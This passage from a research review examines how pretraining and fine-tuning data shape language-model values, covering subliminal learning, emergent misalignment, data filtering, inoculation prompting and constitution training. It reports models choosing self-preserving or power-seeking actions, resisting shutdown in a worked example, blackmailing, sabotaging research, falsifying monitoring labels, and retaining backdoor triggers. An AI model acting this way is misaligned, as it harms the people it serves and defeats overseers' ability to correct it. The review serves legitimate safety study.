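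The effect is fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it in open models only with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of extra ones. It disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the system prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, and in 12.9 per cent when tested without one. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations usually take tens of thousands of examples. However, Clarke and colleagues found that clean data can strengthen a trait carried by a few thousand examples. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that traits can transfer between different models if the teacher answers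 a broad range of questions.

Subliminal learning suggests another explanation for the *Knowingly Wrong* results. In that study too, a model wrote answers under a hidden instruction, and the researchers used LoRA to train a copy of the same model on them. In the instructed version, they told the first model to be incorrect and never admit it, while in the immersive version they told it that the claim was true. The copy might have picked up the first model's deceptive stance from the wording of the answers, regardless of what the copy believed about Brexit. Having people or an unrelated model write the answers would help to test this.

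But it can't explain all emergent misalignment, because the models that Wang and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning became misaligned without a teacher's text to imitate.

### Small training sets and scattered errors

Fine-tuning sets are concentrated and come late in training, like the synthetic documents that researchers used to implant false claims. The wrong answers in fine-tuning sets also all come from the assistant, whereas the errors on web pages come from many other authors. A model can predict a careless blogger's mistakes without learning anything about how it should answer a user.

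Vetter and colleagues came closest to testing this difference. They searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the misaligned features, and found stories of villains, domination and harmful agents. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but it did so after a language model had rewritten the same content as instructions and responses. The question-and-answer format, or the style of machine-written text, apparently matters more than whether the content is harmful.

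Pretraining may still affect how far a later fault spreads. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) finds that the internal directions for traits such as evil form during pretraining and change most early on. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied the share of undesirable data in a small artificial model's pretraining. This made little difference to how misalignment spread from an easy task, but for a hard task, the ratio of the spread to the change on the task itself rose from about 0.20 to 0.37. But cleaner pretraining gives little protection. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), four models with different pretraining data all became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning.

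None of these experiments scattered ordinary factual errors through a pretraining corpus and then measured the model's conduct, so the percentages from fine-tuning shouldn't carry over to pretraining. A corpus in which 10 per cent of the pages contain a mistake is not comparable to a fine-tuning set in which 10 per cent of the assistant's answers are wrong. Subliminal learning is unlikely to matter much in ordinary pretraining, which trains all the parameters and usually starts from scratch.

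The dependence on context is more likely to carry over to pretraining, because a large corpus mixes any bad examples with good ones. Dubiński and colleagues expect models trained on such mixtures to behave well until a prompt resembles the bad examples. The risk should be greatest where pretraining data looks most like fine-tuning data, as in machine-written questions and answers, or a late update in which an assistant repeatedly makes a claim that the model's earlier training data strongly contradicts.

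## Choosing data to instil values

Besides getting facts right, developers want a model to be honest, refuse to help with crimes and let people switch it off, and they choose training data partly for these reasons. They can remove text, keep it, add to it, or change the context in which a model learns from it. Research on factual errors is only a partial guide to these choices, because a corpus with mostly correct facts may still contain few examples of the conduct developers want.

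### Why a vote may not pick the intended conduct

When cooks misremember an oven temperature, their scattered mistakes cancel because they are all trying to recall the same number. People who write about conduct don't share an aim like this. A novelist wants a good plot and an angry commenter wants to hurt somebody, and neither is trying to describe how an AI assistant should behave. The most common conduct in their writing may therefore differ from what a developer intends, and collecting more of the same writing won't correct the difference.

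In an invented example, a corpus contains 100 stories in which an AI learns that its owners plan to shut it down. The AI fights back in 55 of them, accepts the decision in 30 and runs away in 15. A model that fits these stories perfectly has the AI fight back 55 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, this rises to

55² / (55² + 30² + 15²) = 3,025/4,150 ≈ 0.73

and under greedy decoding the AI always fights back. Lower temperatures removed the cooks' scattered mistakes, but here they remove the conduct that the developer wanted.

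The contrast between facts and values isn't absolute, since a popular myth can also outnumber the truth in training data. On everyday matters, most writing reflects the values a developer would want. For example, far more pages condemn poisoning people than recommend it. A model can also learn what people approve of as a fact about people, and scattered mistakes about that should cancel out like any others. But knowing what people approve of doesn't determine how the model will act, just as a novelist who knows that blackmail is wrong can still write a convincing blackmailer. The argument is most persuasive for situations that are new or that writers mostly use for drama, such as an AI facing shutdown.

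In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested what a model learns about such situations from ordinary web text. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on texts about AI safety. Each question puts an AI in a difficult position, such as having to design its own successor, and offers an aligned action and a misaligned one that would help the AI keep its goals or gain power. A model with 6.9 billion parameters, pretrained on unfiltered text, chose the misaligned action 45 per cent of the time on the main set of questions. Choosing at random would give 50 per cent, so the model had learned only a slight preference for the aligned action from web text, much weaker than its preference for a well-known fact over a falsehood.

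Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found a hint of the same problem in a finished model. They placed Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in a fictional scenario where an AI could sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude. They suspect that in situations safety training doesn't cover, the model treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and relies on what it learned about AIs in pretraining. The result fits this explanation, but safety training may simply have tied good conduct to the name Claude.

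### Toxic text that made a model easier to correct

Deleting examples of bad conduct from the training data might make a model behave better. Li and colleagues tested this with toxic language in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They pretrained copies of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, which made up between 0 and 25 per cent of each copy's data.

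Raising the share of toxic text in the training data, up to 20 per cent, made the untreated model more toxic. The researchers then steered each model away from toxicity by shifting the activations of 30 attention heads, small components within its layers. They measured toxicity on two sets of prompts, using a standard score from 0 to 100, and measured the loss on ordinary text to see how much the steering had damaged the model.

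| Training text | Steering | Toxicity, ToxiGen prompts | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | none | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% toxic | none | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean | weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% toxic | weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Clean | strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic | medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% toxic | strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

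It is fairest to compare models with a similar loss. With weak steering, the model that had seen toxic text was less toxic on both sets of prompts. At a loss of about 2.85, it was still far less toxic on ToxiGen but no better on RealToxicityPrompts, so the benefit depends on the test. Toxicity in the steered models was lowest with about 10 per cent toxic text and rose again above that share.

Li and colleagues explain the result by how a model stores a concept. Like facts, concepts have to overlap in a model's activations. The researchers define the entanglement of concept i as

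Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over every other concept j

where each v is a direction of length 1. Entanglement is 0 when the concept's direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 when it coincides with one of them. In a toy network, a rare concept became less entangled as its examples became more common. A model that has seen hardly any toxic text may store toxicity in nearly the same direction as something harmless, so that suppressing one also damages the other. In Olmo-1B itself the evidence is thinner. Probes for toxicity were more accurate in the model trained on 4chan posts, but only by about one percentage point on average.

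The benefit also depended on the method of correction. It was small after fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, when the clean model scored 39.3 on ToxiGen and the model trained with 10 per cent toxic text scored 37.6. It was larger after training on pairs of better and worse answers, when the scores were 38.9 and 27.5. If a developer releases the parameters, anyone who removes the correction is left with a model more toxic than the clean one. The clean text was also unusually clean, so the experiment is better evidence against removing all toxic text than for adding forum posts to a corpus that already contains many.

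### Filtering works better for knowledge

Filtering looks much better when the aim is to keep a model from knowing something. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. Their stricter filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list, or 8.4 per cent of the total. A less strict version sent some of these documents to a classifier, which could restore them. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training.

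The filtered models scored about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but they did no better than chance on biology questions when they had to rate each possible answer without seeing the others. When O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific papers, the filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text undid those safeguards but didn't affect the filtered models.

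Models trained on the filtered data could still use the missing information when a prompt supplied it, so filtering offers little protection if a model can search for the removed papers. The tests also measured factual knowledge, not the ability to do anything dangerous with it.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried replacing accurate information with false information, instead of only removing it. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write false versions of 24,453 existing documents on the subject and added these late in training. This gave no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the models' scores. They suspect that the false documents familiarised the models with the subject, and that rewriting documents one at a time didn't produce a coherent set of false claims. The second explanation fits the work on synthetic documents, where removing contradictions made models believe a claim more firmly.

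A later method removes less of the harmless text. An article about indoor farming may mention food poisoning in one sentence, and a document filter has to keep or drop the whole article. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained a classifier to mark individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. In the most effective version, they replaced each medical token with a blank marker and did not train the model to predict it.

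The largest model trained this way predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. For document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth. Both methods worked better in larger models. Scores on other subjects did not fall, except slightly in biology.

An ignorant model can be easier to control, although the clean model in the toxicity experiment was harder to control. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model with blanked tokens refused medical questions twice as often as an ordinary model and rarely refused anything else. The model with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

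They attribute the difference from toxicity to vocabulary. Medical questions stand out because they contain words that the filtered model has hardly ever had to predict. Toxic sentences are mostly made of ordinary words, so a model that has never seen those words used cruelly has little to help it recognise toxicity. The explanation also implies a drawback, because all the subjects the model hasn't learned look alike to it. The filtered models were worse than ordinary ones at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer would struggle to allow questions about one and refuse the other.

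O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize a broader distinction between precise knowledge and propensities. Precise knowledge comes from a small number of documents, so deleting those documents removes it. A propensity, such as a tendency to insult people or go along with harmful requests, doesn't depend on particular facts and can develop from almost any text. This hypothesis explains most of these results well.

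However, filtering can also affect propensities. Tice and colleagues removed nearly all discussion of AI from one model's training data, along with fiction about sinister non-human minds, and replaced it with other web text. The share of misaligned choices fell from 45 to 31 per cent. Perhaps the filter worked because a model has to know how AIs behave in stories before it can imitate them. If so, the model learned to behave better from text about people than from text about AIs.

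Filters remove only what they detect, and data that passes a filter can still misalign a model, as the harmless-looking false answers did in fine-tuning. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, a project Anthropic describes, suggests an alternative to deleting data. It confines dual-use knowledge to separate modules of a model, which a developer can switch on or off.

### Adding examples of good conduct

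Removing bad examples leaves a model without a precedent to follow, so Tice and colleagues also tried adding examples. For each of 2,671 questions, they generated about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation chooses the aligned action, and about as many in which it chooses the misaligned one. The documents included news articles, research papers and science fiction, and explained why the AI had rejected the alternative. They trained one model on the aligned documents and another on the misaligned ones, and in each case the documents made up about 1 per cent of the training text. They wrote no documents for the remaining 1,503 questions, which came from textbooks.

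| Training text | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned documents added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked far better than removing bad ones, and doing both worked about as well as only adding good ones. Even at a one per cent share, the new documents could easily outnumber existing stories about an AI in exactly these situations, because such stories are rare. The number of documents for each question is also within the range at which models in other experiments began to adopt an implanted claim.

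Every model then went through the same later training, with 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When a prompt also asked the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained with aligned documents chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, and the ordinary model did so 34 per cent of the time. The gap shrank from 36 points before this training to 25 after it, so most of the benefit remained.

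Surprisingly, after the later training, the model that had read the misaligned documents was less misaligned than the ordinary one. This resembles the toxicity result, and Tice and colleagues suggest that the later training could correct the behaviour more easily because the model had a clearer representation of it. Relying on this would be risky, because misaligned documents added closer to the end of pretraining left the finished model worse.

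Developers can also add the aligned documents late in pretraining. One version of the model trained on 500 million tokens of them in the last 1 per cent of pretraining, about a tenth of the amount in the main experiment. After further training, it chose the misaligned action 15.2 per cent of the time, compared with 13.2 per cent for the model that had trained on them throughout.

The models may simply have learned which kind of answer to pick, since the documents described the same dilemmas as the test and the test offered only two options. The textbook questions are some evidence against this, because they had no matching documents. But the same model wrote all the questions in the same format, and the aligned options may share a recognisable tone. Choosing from a list is also very different from acting well over a long task, which models of this size can't do. The documents also didn't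 protect the models from emergent misalignment.

Average scores on seven tests fell by two to four points, which Tice and colleagues describe as a minimal loss of general ability. Two tests showed larger drops in the model trained on aligned documents throughout. Its accuracy fell from 85 to 74 per cent on a science test and from 66 to 55 per cent on PIQA, where random guessing would score 50 per cent. The versions trained on these documents only late in training lost less on both tests. Each version was trained only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

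### Training on a character's reactions

Another way to give a model a character is to train it on examples of how that character talks. The model can learn more from these examples than the responses they contain. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from a theory in cognitive behavioural therapy that a core belief about oneself, such as "I am incapable", shapes how a person reacts to events, explains them and copes with them.

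The researchers had GPT-4o write the immediate reactions that a person with a particular core belief might have to everyday events, such as a late bus. The six beliefs were that one is worthless, unlovable or incapable, and the opposites of these. Hardly any of the reactions named the belief. The researchers then fine-tuned copies of ten open models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, training each copy on about 343 reactions from a single belief. They gave each model a questionnaire written by clinicians, with six possible replies to every situation, one for each belief.

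The analysis covered only kinds of reply that the models hadn't been trained to give, such as explaining why something happened or choosing how to cope. Before training, the models chose the reply that matched any given belief 16.7 per cent of the time on average. After training, they chose the reply that matched the trained belief 31 to 41 per cent of the time. Training on neutral reactions to the same events didn't have this effect.

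A model's general mood explains only part of the change. When a model shifted towards positive or negative replies, about half of those replies expressed the trained belief, compared with the third we would expect from mood alone. The exception was the belief of being unlovable, which made models choose "worthless" replies even more often than "unlovable" ones.

The most striking effect was on factual questions. Models trained on the reactions of someone who felt incapable were 2.7 to 5.6 times as likely to answer "I don't know" as those trained on the reactions of someone who felt capable, even on questions that both could answer correctly. When the researchers removed that option, both versions got about the same number right. Declining to answer is useful when a model would otherwise guess an obscure birthday, but here it replaced correct answers. Nothing in the training data was false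 or harmful, so a filter for false or harmful text would not have removed it.

The effect shrank but did not disappear when the reactions were not presented as the model's own. In Llama-3.1-8B, the model's own replies shifted its choices by 22.0 points. The same sentences shifted them by 16.5 points when presented as somebody else's thoughts and by 11.2 when presented as examples on a therapy worksheet. Mixing in reactions from a different belief weakened the trained belief more than mixing in neutral ones. Inconsistent examples of character therefore seem to weaken each other's effects, much as independent factual errors do, while the effects of examples written from a single point of view accumulate.

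Wu and colleagues recommend checking first-person data for the beliefs it expresses as well as for its content. This is sensible advice for anyone building a companion or counselling chatbot. It is less clear how much it matters for a general assistant, because the models in the study learned from a small set of uniform examples at the end of training. The effect also fell to between 44 and 88 per cent of its original size when the researchers changed or removed the system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before a conversation. The models showed almost no emergent misalignment, so a change in self-image does not necessarily make a model malicious.

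### Asking for bad behaviour during training

Sometimes a developer wants to keep training data that could also teach unwanted behaviour. For example, a set of programming examples may teach useful skills but contain security flaws. In inoculation prompting, the developer keeps the examples unchanged but adds a system prompt during training that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leaves the prompt out when people use the model.

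*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. A model fine-tuned on them learned both habits. When the researchers added "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example, the model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

The same method reduced emergent misalignment. Models fine-tuned on insecure code were much less misaligned in general when the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" preceded the training examples, though they still wrote insecure code. The method also worked when the training data consisted of answers expressing odd tastes in art and music, which cause some misalignment even though they contain nothing harmful.

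This is probably because the prompt already makes the behaviour likely. Suppose a model would answer in Spanish 1 per cent of the time without the prompt and 95 per cent of the time with it. The loss from the choice of language is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, without the prompt and −ln 0.95, or about 0.05, with it. With the prompt, training has almost nothing to correct, so it changes the model's usual habits very little. A similar effect may explain why models didn't learn false claims from conversations that began with an instruction to pretend.

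Two findings support this explanation. Prompts of similar length and wording that didn't mention the unwanted behaviour gave no protection. A separate paper by Wichers and colleagues, also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found that the more strongly a prompt brought out a trait in the original model, the better it prevented the model from learning it. Sometimes the prompt left the model with less of the trait than it had before training.

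Developers may want to label bad examples rather than delete them, because the same examples may teach something useful. They also don't always need to know which examples are bad, as they would to delete them. Tan and colleagues mixed 6,000 samples of secure code with 6,000 insecure samples that contained a trigger. In every example, they told the model that it was evil only when the user's message contained an unusual token. This largely disabled the backdoor without revealing the trigger or marking the poisoned examples.

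But the bad behaviour can often still be triggered. Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated models passed the standard tests but gave misaligned answers when a system prompt resembled the one from training. Harmless prompts of a similar form, and even prompts with the opposite meaning, could also trigger these answers. Misalignment was lower, but still present, when the model had written its own training examples or when the examples included reasoning.

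*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) suggests why the meaning of the prompt matters so little. The prompts that brought back the most bad behaviour produced activations close to those of the inoculation prompt, and this closeness predicted the behaviour's return better than any comparison of the wording. The problem remains when the method is used earlier in training. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word to mark unsafe text during midtraining. Every later prompt containing the word raised misalignment, and prompts that negated it or used ordinary synonyms often did too.

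Other data in the mixture can make this worse. Clean examples can strengthen a backdoor, and Clarke and colleagues found that an inoculation prompt can serve as the trigger. They trained Qwen3-8B on examples of cheating at a task's scoring rules, all with an inoculation prompt. The model gave misaligned answers to 6.7 per cent of questions under that prompt, about the same as before training. When four fifths of the training examples were instead honest answers with an ordinary prompt, the rate under the inoculation prompt rose to 15.7 per cent, while the rate under the ordinary prompt didn't change.

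Training on good examples afterwards has a similar weakness. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. The models behaved well on the standard questions but could still give misaligned answers when a prompt asked for output in the form of code. All these methods reduce bad behaviour overall, so they can still be worth using. A developer who uses them should also test the model with prompts that resemble the bad data, because the standard questions may not reveal the bad behaviour that remains.

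### Teaching the reasons for good conduct

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, a document that describes how they should behave and that the company uses in training. The previous version listed separate principles. The new one mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, but keeps some firm rules for especially serious cases.

Including reasons in training examples might help because the same good behaviour can have different causes. An AI that declines to blackmail an engineer may care about the engineer, may fear getting caught, or may not have noticed the opportunity. A model trained on this example can learn to act as any of these characters, and they will behave differently in other situations. An explanation that mentions the harm to the engineer makes the model more likely to learn the character that cares. But the model could still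 learn a character that only recites the explanation, so only experiments can show how much reasons help.

In several experiments at Anthropic, Kutasov and colleagues used fictional dilemmas in which an AI working on its own could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did such things 22 per cent of the time. The researchers then fine-tuned it on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faced a similar temptation and didn't give in. This lowered the rate only to 15 per cent.

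They then generated new responses with an extra instruction that encouraged the AI to think about its values, and removed the instruction before training. In these responses, the AI again behaved well but also discussed the ethics of its choice. The rate fell to about 3 per cent, and to about 1 per cent with nearly three times as much data. The results were similar when each method used the same number of examples.

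A different dataset did as well with one twenty-eighth as much text. In it, the assistant advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma, so the AI itself isn't tempted to misbehave. The model trained on this advice also did best in a broader check for misbehaviour, which suggests that it had learned something more general than how to pass one test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained directly on dilemmas like those in the test and almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved more often than later models in unfamiliar situations.

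These experiments don't fully isolate the effect of giving reasons. The most important step in preparing the advice was the last, in which Claude rewrote each response to fit the constitution better. Without that step, the misalignment rate was 19 per cent, hardly better than with no training. The rewrite could have improved the judgement, tone and thoroughness of the advice as well as its reasoning. A cleaner test would keep the decisions and length the same and vary only whether the responses give reasons.

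Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution, mixed with stories about AIs that behave well. None of the documents or stories were about blackmail, but the models' blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. The models learned the content of the constitution better from documents than from the same material rewritten as conversations. The researchers suggest that a model treats documents as sources of fact, whereas a conversation about unfamiliar facts may teach it that the assistant makes things up.

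A model might memorise such documents without acting on them. In response, Kutasov and colleagues point out that models which remembered the constitution best also gave better answers to open questions about values and were less likely to blackmail. However, models that had read more text generally did better on all three measures, so the amount of training could explain the pattern. The models also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, which suggests they had learned some of the constitution as facts about a character called Claude.

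The benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning, at least in small models trained to avoid harm. The researchers don't claim that the method would stop a model from learning to cheat if its rewards encouraged cheating. The experiments support training on reasons, but none of them compared the old list of principles with the new explanations, so they don't show that the new constitution works better. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) gives the model a randomly chosen constitution with each training prompt, so the model has to learn to apply whichever principles it receives rather than a fixed set. That would make values easier to change, but they would also depend more on whoever writes the prompt.

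Good results on these dilemmas may not carry over to other kinds of work. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four further failures in leading models from several developers: models sabotaged code, helped with fraud, falsified labels meant for monitoring AI systems, and coached whistleblowers.
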